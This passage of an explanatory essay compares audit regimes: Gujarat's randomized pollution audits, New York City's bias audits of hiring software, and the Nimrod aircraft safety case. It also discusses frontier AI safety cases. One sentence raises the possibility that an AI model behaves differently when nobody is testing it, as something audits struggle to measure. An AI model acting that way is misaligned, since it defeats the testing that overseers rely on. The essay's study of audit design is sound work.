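The ratios are upper limits, because auditors probably made some mistakes in the other direction too. Still, the new rules turned a weak test into one about as informative as the invented test B, which had a ratio of 8. Some false reporting continued under the new rules. For particulate matter, auditors reported 39% of readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

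To check whether the new rules had simply attracted better auditors, the researchers compared results within audit firms that worked under both systems at once, as 15 of the 34 firms did in the second year. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at its new-rules plants than at its old-rules plants. A comparison that also uses the repeat measurements found a difference in the same direction, but it had fewer data, and a difference of that size could have arisen by chance about one time in eight.

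In Gujarat, asking which audit firms were honest would not have helped the board much, because the same firm could be fairly reliable at one plant and unreliable at another in the same season. The board would have learned more from asking who chose and paid the auditor.

### Less pollution, mostly from the dirtiest plants

The experiment also tested whether truthful audits lead to cleaner plants. About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network J-PAL, reports this as a 28% reduction. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

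The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The dirtiest plants made the cuts, but they often stayed over the limit. A likely reason is that a plant slightly over the limit risked little if an auditor reported it honestly. When the board's own inspectors found a reading less than one and a half times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%.

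The size of the average fall in pollution depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the fall from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine, because those plants had records of violations and their other samples were also very dirty. They estimate the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at about $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive.

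### Limits of the experiment

The researchers tested the four changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The experiment therefore can't show whether random assignment or central payment would have worked on its own.

There are some hints about which parts of the reform mattered. Reported pollution at new-rules plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. Nobody randomized that timing, so something else could have changed with the new year, but plants under the old rules showed no such jump. The bonus can't explain the reform's whole effect, since auditors at new-rules plants reported higher pollution from the start. There is also tentative evidence that the repeat measurements helped. Late in the experiment, audit firms that had recently had a client's readings repeated became more accurate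 at their old-rules plants, perhaps because they realized that readings there could be repeated too.

Better auditing also does nothing about plants that avoid it. In each year, between 26% and 36% of the plants in each group filed no audit. Some had closed or were not eligible, but others chose to risk a penalty, and the researchers suspect that under the old rules the dirtiest plants were especially likely to skip the audit. The experiment was also short, and over a longer period the staff who repeat the measurements might start colluding with the auditors. Someone would then have to check those staff as well.

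The measurement is the hardest feature to reproduce elsewhere. An engineer can return to the same chimney ten days later, measure it again in the same units and compare the result with a legal limit. Without these repeat measurements, the researchers could not have counted the false passes or calculated the bonus. Many questions in a safety audit of an AI company, such as whether a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, can't be measured like this. A second auditor could rerun the tests and catch a first auditor who had skipped them or misreported the scores. But if the two disagreed about what the scores meant, neither opinion could be treated as the correct answer.

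Assigning a new auditor every year may also be a bad idea where the work is complicated. Duflo and colleagues point out that a financial auditor needs time to learn a client's books, so longer assignments might be better there.

### What Gujarat adopted

The board approved the reform in 2012 and, after the High Court agreed, introduced it across the state in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a follow-up by the organization that helped fund the experiment, found that board officials were still reading the audit reports themselves instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. None of them gave a reason. A former official recalled that "only a few of the suggestions which were practicable were taken up".

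This was a serious omission, because repeat measurements discourage false readings and would also show the board whether its audits had become more accurate. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL gives an accuracy figure for the statewide system, so the 80% cut in false reports has been shown only in the experiment. Regulators in the states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted on versions of the scheme but changed nothing, and their rules still let plants certify their own compliance.

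Gujarat has since come to rely less on auditors' visits for particulate matter, because instruments at plants in Surat send live readings to the regulator. In a later experiment, some of the same researchers tested a permit market there rather than repeating the audit experiment. Plants that had to trade permits for their emissions cut them by 20 to 30%.

India's national rules now include part of the reform. In August 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the Environment Audit Rules, which call for random assignment of auditors. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, and one clause lets auditors accept audits assigned by the company behind a project, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a post on the blog Law and Other Things, argues that the underlying incentives remain uncorrected and suggests that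 regulators review a random subset of audits. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* calls for pooled fees and repeat audits, both of which were tested in Gujarat. It is too early to judge the results. The government put the National Productivity Council, a public body, in charge of certifying auditors in March 2026, and in late May the council's website still listed application forms as available soon.

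### Where the auditee still pays

When Duflo and colleagues published the experiment, the audited party hired the auditor directly in every audit market they knew of. They cite a study that compared the ratings of a credit rating agency paid by the companies it rates with those of an agency paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

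Carbon offsets are a more recent example. A company buys credits from, say, a forest-protection project instead of cutting its own emissions, and an auditor hired by the project's developer checks that the climate benefit is real. Giles and Coglianese (2025) report in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* that more than 80% of the credits issued might not reflect real reductions. They blame both money and unconscious bias in the client's favor, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025). In Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025), Giles calls rejecting a project "potentially fatal" for an auditor.

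In a related study, the same two researchers examined 95 projects registered with Verra, the largest voluntary credit registry, that earlier research had found to be greatly overstated. According to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025), 64% of the Verra-approved auditors still active at the end of 2024 had validated at least one of these projects, which makes it hard to blame a few rogue firms. The figure does not measure how often auditors pass bad projects, because the researchers started from known failures, and a firm that had validated one bad project and hundreds of sound ones would still count among the 64%. It also does not separate the effect of payment from the difficulty of the task. An offset auditor has to judge how many trees would have been lost without the project, which nobody can measure directly.

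The usual defense of letting auditees pay, that auditors have reputations to protect, has some merit. In a companion paper, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat. A clean plant might pay extra for such an auditor if it wanted the board to believe it was clean. But the board treated nearly all the reports as worthless, so a clean plant had little reason to pay for an accurate one.

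## New York City's bias audits of hiring software and the critique of audit culture

Gujarat's pollution audits stayed compulsory for years although the regulator made little use of them. In *The Audit Explosion* (1994), a pamphlet for the British think tank Demos, the accounting scholar Michael Power had described how auditing can persist despite its failures. He was writing about Britain, where audits had recently spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management. A New York City law that requires employers to commission and publish "bias audits" of their hiring software is a good test of his critique.

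### Power's critique

Power argued that auditors often examine an organization's control systems rather than its work. A large organization does too much for an outsider to inspect, so the auditor checks whether it has procedures for checking itself. For example, a university's auditors can confirm, without sitting in on a lecture, that every department reviews its courses, and the university passes even if those reviews are empty.

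He also thought that organizations reshape their activities to make them auditable. They have to produce records that an outsider can check, so their staff put more effort into work that leaves such records. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, building on a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart, made a related point about British universities in *'Improving Ratings'* (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

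Power observed that when an audit fails, people usually ask for more auditing. If a company collapses soon after its auditors approved the accounts, people blame those auditors or demand stricter standards, and few ask whether an audit could ever have done what the public expected of it. Power wanted less checking from a distance and more room for local judgment, not an end to audits.

Josephine Maltby, another accounting scholar, rejected Power's diagnosis in *There Is No Such Thing as Audit Society* (2008), a rereading of his pamphlet. Critics often object that Power used the word "audit" for very different activities, from checking a company's books to rating a university's teaching, and had little systematic evidence that they all had the same effects. Power revisited his argument in *The Audit Society: Second Thoughts* (2000) and *Evaluating the Audit Explosion* (2003), and came to treat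 the effects of auditing as a question that needed more research. The critics' objection is a good reason to test his claims on one kind of audit at a time.

### What Local Law 144 requires

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls it the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer or employment agency may use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants for jobs in the city only if an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year.

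Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), auditors do not count as independent if they work for the employer or the software vendor, helped develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. The department keeps no list of approved auditors, and the employer or vendor still hires the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat.

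The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. The summary must include the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, how each group fared, and the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool.

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 30% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, and no group has a higher rate, the ratio for Black applicants is 30/50, or 0.6. For tools that score applicants, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the overall median instead of the selection rate. A full audit has 23 ratios, covering two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories and the 14 combinations of the two.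 The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

Power's complaint about control systems doesn't apply to New York City's bias audits, because the auditor calculates outcomes for applicants and doesn't have to examine the employer's procedures.

US regulators have long used a ratio of 0.8 as a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination (the "four-fifths rule"), but Local Law 144 sets no ratio below which a tool fails its audit. According to guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the law requires no particular action whatever the result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) includes a worked example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the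 tool without breaking Local Law 144.

If every employer complied, fair and unfair tools would all have had a bias audit, so the fact that a tool had been audited would be no evidence of fairness (a likelihood ratio of 1). Only the impact ratios reported in the audit could distinguish fair tools from unfair ones.

### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different obligations. An employer that gives a program's score 40% of the weight and a recruiter's opinion another 40% does not need an audit, but one that weights them at 41% and 39% does.

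Each employer makes this judgment for itself, and Wright and colleagues found no formal way to challenge it. Lobbyists tried to influence the definition while the city drafted its rules, and *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that industry helped shape it.

Power expected organizations to rearrange their work so that auditors could check it. New York's definition instead gives employers a reason to avoid audits, since an employer that gives its software a little less weight, or says that it does, doesn't need one. That may sometimes be a good result, if recruiters exercise more judgment, but an outsider can't tell whether they do.

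### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In the fall of 2023, 155 student investigators at Cornell University looked for audits and notices from 391 employers. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, Wright and colleagues could confirm 18 posted audits and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had posted both.

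Of the 391 employers, 124 had no job open in New York City at the time, so they had no reason to post anything. Of the 267 that did, 14 had posted an audit, or about 5%. The students did not submit applications, so they could not have seen notices that employers send only to applicants. The sample also came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, and other employers may behave differently.

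An employer without a posted audit may be breaking the law, may not use such software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the law's definition. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they can't calculate a compliance rate because nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

### What state auditors found in the same companies

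In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law. The city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's blog post. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) gives the same figures.

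If the state auditors were right about all 17 potential instances of non-compliance, the city had caught about 6% of them. One company may account for several instances, and nobody had proved a violation. Even so, the gap is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases. The state's finding also suggests that at least some of the silence in New York is real non-compliance, which the students could not establish.

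The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the Comptroller's verdict that enforcement was "ineffective". According to the Comptroller's announcement, carried by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

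Complaints did not fill the gap. According to the vendor's post, the department received two in about two years, and only three of 12 test calls reached the right place. In its guidance, the department asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, but applicants whose employer broke the law by sending no notice would seldom know either.

State auditors repeated the city's checks on the same companies and learned how much the city had missed. Their audit of how the city enforced its audit law, which ended in 13 recommendations, looks like Power's pattern of failure leading to more audit, but the extra audit was useful, as the repeat measurements were in Gujarat.

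### Why so few audits?

The narrow definition probably accounts for many of the missing audits. When Wright and colleagues wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. These replies are weak evidence about the other employers, because employers with a ready answer were more likely to reply. Some of the 23 may well have been right. The researchers knew of no vendor selling a tool that fully replaces human judgment in hiring, so whether the law applies nearly always depends on how much weight the employer gives the software.

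Several auditors told interviewers that they had clients who paid for audits of tools the law covered and then kept the results private, which the law's scope can't explain. Wright and colleagues suspect these employers were following legal advice. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a plaintiff or a federal investigator, and a lawsuit may cost far more than the city's penalties, which run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single violation. One employer removed a report that had shown ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It did not answer the researchers' questions, and it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

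The legal risk has since changed. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that a federal memo in June 2026 argued against enforcement based on disparate impact, meaning practices that look neutral but put one group at a disadvantage. Impact ratios are evidence of disparate impact, so if employers withheld audits mainly for fear of federal investigators, more audits should now appear. But private plaintiffs can still sue, and Mills describes an ongoing discrimination case against the software vendor Workday.

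Weak enforcement strengthens the other explanations. If the city seldom checks, an employer with a doubtful claim to exemption has little reason to test it, and a lawyer can more easily recommend silence when the likely penalty is zero. Deliberate evasion is the hardest to measure because from outside it looks the same as an honest reading of the definition. The evidence does not show how much each cause contributes, but it is hard to believe that nearly all the missing audits have innocent explanations.

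### What the published ratios show

In the audits that employers published, Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found that 53% of them included at least one ratio below 0.8. The share of audits with a low ratio can be much higher than the share of ratios that are low, because a full audit has many ratios. If 3% of ratios fell below 0.8 independently of one another, about half of all full audits would contain at least one.

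A low ratio doesn't prove discrimination either. In the city's "culture fit" example, only 12 applicants are Asian women, and three of them score above the median. If one more did, their ratio would rise from 0.33 to 0.44.

High ratios can mislead too, and missing data are one reason. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to a single group:

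lowest possible selection rate = selected / (applicants + unknown)

highest possible selection rate = (selected + unknown) / (applicants + unknown)

In another worked example in the city's rule, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.84, but the sex or race of 250 more applicants is unknown. If all 250 were Black, the ratio would be 0.51 if the tool rejected them all and 1.27 if it selected them all. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that both cases are extreme. Under such extreme assumptions, 70% of the ratios in the real audits could fall below 0.8, compared with 28% if the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others.

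Auditors may also pool data from several employers, even when they hire for different kinds of jobs. Suppose one employer's software selects 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and another's selects 40 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women. Each employer has a ratio of 0.67, but the pooled ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

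Using the median causes a similar problem for tools that score applicants. If equal numbers of men and women apply and half of each group scores above the median, the ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top tenth, and three quarters of that tenth are men, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview.

The worst audits had no clear connection to the tool. The rule lets auditors use "test data" when an employer has too few real records, and the department sets no standards for it. About 16% of the audit reports used test data. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores will give every group roughly the same result, so these audits could not distinguish a biased tool from a fair one.

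Some companies nevertheless described the results in sweeping terms. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool in any respect.

### The case for a first step

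Wright and colleagues criticize the law but credit it with making employers measure outcomes, discuss what their software does and consider whether they need it. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City to comply. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, because the people who took over the screening may be more biased than the software was.

Publishing the audits has also let outsiders find faults in them. Gerchick and colleagues could criticize the random scores and missing data only because companies had posted their audits. Before the law, applicants and researchers had hardly any such figures. A badly made table is also easier to correct when it is public.

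This is a reasonable defense of publishing ratios, but a weaker defense of telling applicants that someone has audited the software. When the law took effect, news reports said companies would have to prove their hiring software was free of bias, but the law has never required that. In O'Neill's terms, an applicant who believed those reports would have placed trust based on evidence that did not exist.

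Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they wrote in 2025. The department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations in the Comptroller's audit, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI performs bias audits, so it gains if employers expect stricter enforcement. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, is better evidence of a change. It describes more aggressive enforcement by the department in general under Sam Levine, who became commissioner early in 2026 and has more money and staff. That makes action on hiring software more likely, though it doesn't show that any has happened.

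### Audits that would tell applicants something

Critics use "audit-washing", by analogy with greenwashing, for audits that make a product or company look acceptable without checking much. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) reviewed audits by academics, journalists, regulators, law firms and others, and found that only some led to any accountability. They write that auditors under contract can get access to a system, but the company they are checking often selects and pays them. Outside researchers and campaigners are independent but struggle to get the data.

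For New York, the most valuable change would be to make a missing audit a sign of noncompliance. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to every tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit with the city before using a tool, and the city to keep all audits in one public place. Some employers and auditors now replace last year's audit with the new one at the same web address. If the city adopted both proposals, it could compare the software that employers use with the audits they have filed.

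The audit should use the cutoff that the employer actually uses, give a range to account for missing data, and clearly explain any pooling. The city could then recalculate a random sample of ratios from the original records. This would be much easier than repeating most tests of an AI system, because the applicants and decisions are already on file. Recalculation would catch arithmetic mistakes and invented data, but not a misleading choice of data, so the rules would have to specify beforehand which data to use.

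Whether the law should also set a minimum ratio is a harder question. Wright and colleagues think that even an arbitrary floor could improve the law, since an audit that no tool can fail puts little pressure on anyone. But Strathern's warning applies here, because employers already have a reason to aim for 0.8 and can reach it without making the tool fairer, by changing the period, the pool or the test data. A floor would make them more tempted to do this and to hide bad results, so it makes sense only once the city controls the data and knows who must file.

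Better ratios still wouldn't let applicants compare the software with human recruiters. The law requires employers to tell applicants how to request an alternative selection process, but not to provide one. An applicant who reads that a program has a ratio of 0.75 might prefer a human recruiter, but employers don't have to publish the recruiter's ratio, which could be lower.

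## The Nimrod aircraft's safety case

New York City's law specifies which ratios auditors must calculate, but it doesn't require anyone to argue that those ratios show a hiring tool is fair. Operators in several dangerous British industries must make that kind of argument, which engineers call a safety case. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, published by the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military aircraft, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". The engineers state a claim, present their evidence, explain why the evidence supports the claim, and name the conditions under which the claim holds.

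### Why checklists were not enough

Until the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, British workplace safety rules mostly prescribed specific solutions to known dangers. Regulators wrote them one industry at a time, usually after an accident, and could not keep up with new technology. The Act set goals instead and left operators to work out how to meet them. It did not require safety cases, but high-risk industries increasingly used them to show that they complied. In 1988 an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry led to regulations that required safety cases offshore. Cullen called them "the means by which the operator demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities", so the operator had to convince its own staff first.

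Checklists also hide the reasoning behind them. Rushby points out in *Safety Cases for Certification* that standards usually list the evidence a developer must produce but leave the claims and the argument implicit. For example, a standard may require tests to exercise a program's logic to a certain degree without making clear whether this is meant to show that the testing was good or that the program's requirements were. The committee behind the standard presumably discussed such questions, but according to *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, committees generally don't record the argument. An engineer with a new kind of system therefore can't check whether the old reasoning still applies.

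### A small example

An invented aircraft has a fuel pipe and a hot-air pipe in the same compartment. Its engineers claim that a fire there is extremely unlikely to destroy the aircraft, as long as the aircraft is less than 20 years old and does not refuel in midair. They break the claim into three sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Fuel seldom leaks into the compartment | Pressure tests on the pipe joints; the fleet's leak records |
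| Leaked fuel seldom touches anything hot enough to ignite it | Temperatures measured in flight; inspections of the insulation |
| The extinguishers nearly always put out a fire | Trial fires in a full-size copy of the compartment |

The argument is that the aircraft is lost only if all three safeguards fail at once. If each fails one time in a thousand, and the failures are independent, that happens on one flight in a billion. But a burst hot-air pipe might both damage the fuel joints and ignite the fuel. If this happens on one flight in 100,000, the risk rises to about 11 in a billion, even though each safeguard's own failure rate is still one in a thousand. Better tests of the separate safeguards would not reveal the problem, so a reviewer has to examine the argument that combines them.

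The stated conditions matter just as much, because the engineers have to argue the safety case again if the air force later adds refueling equipment or keeps the aircraft flying for 30 years.

### The loss of XV230

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, refueled in midair over southern Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds of finishing, the crew received warnings of a fire in the bomb bay and of smoke or hydraulic mist in another bay. They sent a mayday and turned toward Kandahar airfield. Six minutes after the first warning, the pilot of another aircraft saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people on board died. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) said that the crew had no chance of controlling the fire, because they could not reach the part of the fuselage where it was burning and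 that part had no automatic fire suppression.

Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation lawyer, led the official investigation, which the government published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). His executive summary, which a training company reprints as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during refueling and ignited on a hot-air duct. The manufacturers created the danger in three steps, fitting the first duct in about 1969, extending the hot-air system in about 1979 and installing permanent refueling equipment in about 1989. By then, fuel could reach pipes as hot as 400 degrees in a bay without fire suppression, so the Nimrod lacked all three safeguards in the invented example.

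BAE Systems, which had taken over from those manufacturers, replied that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Most of the wreckage disappeared, but British accident investigators and the US Air Force Safety Center both confirmed the main findings of the military's earlier inquiry, which had also blamed leaking fuel and the hot duct.

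### Who wrote, checked and accepted the safety case

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. Work on the Nimrod's safety case lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, so it had to look for design flaws that its own predecessors had introduced. The MOD team in charge of the Nimrod fleet carried out the third phase, and QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser.

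When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning the risk had not yet been shown to be under control, and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot-air duct, was in both groups. For many of the open hazards, the company had only vaguely recommended further work. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately concealed the scale of these gaps from its customer and gave the impression that the job was complete.

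The MOD team could have discovered the gaps by reading the reports carefully. It put a relatively junior person in charge of the project and signed off the work without checking it properly. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the crucial handover meeting and later signed off too, without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

The MOD team then graded the outstanding hazards itself and marked H73 "Tolerable". The team's leader, George Baber, told the inquest that they had rated an explosion in that bay "improbable", Army Technology reported. He said a higher rating would have led to further action. Hardly anyone at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, knew the safety case existed, though the engineers there knew the aircraft best.

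The paperwork showed that three organizations had examined the Nimrod and approved the result. But QinetiQ's adviser signed without reading the report, and would have signed a bad report as readily as a good one. The signature therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1, which means it gave little evidence of whether the report was good.

In his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the safety case "missed obvious risks". That is only half right for the duct, because BAE Systems had put H73 on its list of hazards. The method had identified the hazard, but people then failed to finish assessing it. This makes it easier to believe the review's conclusion that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

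### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave argues that so many people did the work so badly mainly because they assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", as it had flown successfully for 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork.

Thirty years without a catastrophic fire isn't strong evidence of safety when such accidents are rare. A fleet that averages one such fire every ten years still has a 5% chance of going 30 years without one. The Nimrod's permanent refueling equipment was only about 15 years old when BAE Systems handed over its work, and the chance of going 15 years without a fire at that rate is 22%. The aircraft were also aging and flying more missions over places such as Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, so some of the safe years had come under easier conditions.

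There were also warnings, including fuel leaks on Nimrods in the 1970s and 1980s and a ruptured hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004. In 1998 a team assessing the fleet's airworthiness had reported too few staff, declining experience and growing demands on old aircraft. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, quotes notes of a meeting that September which described these concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". Officials wanted hard evidence from people who said the fleet was in danger, but people who believed it was safe needed only to point to its record.

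The same chapter describes how the MOD's logistics branch had to cut its output costs by 20% in five years while repeatedly reorganizing. Baber said he felt "abandoned" when the MOD removed a tier of senior officers above him. Haddon-Cave thought the cuts partly explained the team's failures but did not excuse them.

*CoDefeater* (2024), a paper on finding weaknesses in safety arguments, cites the Nimrod as an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and interpret evidence in ways that support existing beliefs. The term fits the assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway, but it fits the handover less well. QinetiQ did not read BAE Systems' reports, so it could not have misinterpreted the evidence in them, and the concealment that Haddon-Cave described was not an unconscious bias.

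### The charge against arguing for safety

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, makes a broader criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe, and objects that people asked to produce such an argument will tend to collect evidence that supports it, even if they are honest and careful. An engineer who sets out to show that a system is dangerous will run different tests and notice different results.

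Haddon-Cave had come to a similar view. He listed a dozen common faults of military safety cases. They tended to be "self-fulfilling prophesies", because their writers argued that an aircraft was safe and did not examine how its hazards might make it unsafe. They were often too long, which consultants used to justify their invoices, and they often gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. He also warned about the diagrams in which engineers lay out claims and evidence. Some he had seen were yards long, and he thought their complexity gave people false comfort.

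Haddon-Cave complained that auditors of safety cases looked at the process more than the substance, much as Michael Power had said of audits in general. A witness to the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had made the same complaint, saying that auditors checked whether a railway company was following its accepted safety case but seldom asked whether the safety case was any good.

The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* uses the Nimrod to illustrate a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe. Writing a bad safety case therefore also takes time that people could have spent on engineering work.

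### Looking for reasons the claim is false

Supporters of safety cases accept much of this criticism and have tried to build the search for contrary evidence into the method. They call a reason to doubt a claim a "defeater". *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think the claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt that the evidence supports it. For the invented aircraft, records of repeated fuel leaks would rebut the first sub-claim. If the engineers had pressure-tested only new joints, that would undercut the evidence for the sub-claim, because old joints might leak more.

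*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to advanced AI models, requires a team to treat a claim as unsupported until the team has resolved every defeater against it. The team must also treat every claim that depends on it as unsupported, up to the top-level claim that the system is safe. If the Nimrod team had followed this rule, the open entry for H73 alone would have prevented it from calling the aircraft safe. The rule would not have stopped the team from closing the entry with a bad judgment, as it did when it marked the hazard "Tolerable".

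*Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends that engineers search for defeaters systematically and record what they find. They can also write a counter-case, a full argument that the system is not safe. This directly answers Leveson's objection, since somebody then has the job of arguing that the system is dangerous. The paper calls competent outside reviewers a good defense against confirmation bias, but notes that they usually arrive late and only occasionally. It also warns against excessive caution, which can fill a safety case with unnecessary evidence and lead to the rejection of good systems.

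The search for defeaters can itself become a formality. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) notes that without a systematic method, the results depend on the reviewers' expertise and may suffer from the same confirmation bias. A team could fill its safety case with weak objections and refute them all. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and asks authors to record how serious each defeater is, why they included it and, if they dismissed it, why. An outsider can then at least judge whether the objections were worth answering. *CoDefeater* explores whether language models could suggest defeaters that engineers have missed.

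Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, thinks that a better process will matter more than better notation and software. He wants engineers to look for ways a system may be unsafe, and he criticizes safety cases written after the design is finished. The Nimrod's was an extreme example, written more than 30 years after the first aircraft entered service. A designer who finds a flaw early can simply move a pipe, but finding the same flaw that late may mean grounding a fleet.

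Independent challenge is another common remedy, but the Nimrod already had an independent adviser. This was QinetiQ, a separate company, which never clarified its role and did not ask BAE Systems hard questions. Tim Kelly, a safety-case researcher at the University of York whom Haddon-Cave quotes, observed that a safety case needs people who can build the argument and people who can attack it, and that the second skill is too often missing. A reviewer also needs enough time to read the documents and the authority to withhold a signature.

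### Haddon-Cave's reforms

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when used properly. He proposed that the MOD rename them "Risk Cases", so that authors would start from the need to manage risks instead of assuming safety. Each aircraft would have one concise risk case, which its owners would keep up to date throughout its life. The regulator or the armed forces would write it themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.

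He also proposed a new definition, "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP". ALARP, or "as low as reasonably practicable", is a British legal standard that requires an operator to keep reducing a risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. This is a more modest claim than calling a system safe, and it prompts the reader to ask which risks remain.

Bringing the work in-house would have given the maintainers at Kinloss a chance to mention the leaks. But that would not have been enough, because the MOD's own team graded H73 "Tolerable". People who run a fleet know it well, but they also want to keep it flying. Haddon-Cave's separate proposal for an independent airworthiness authority addresses that conflict, and the MOD set up the Military Aviation Authority.

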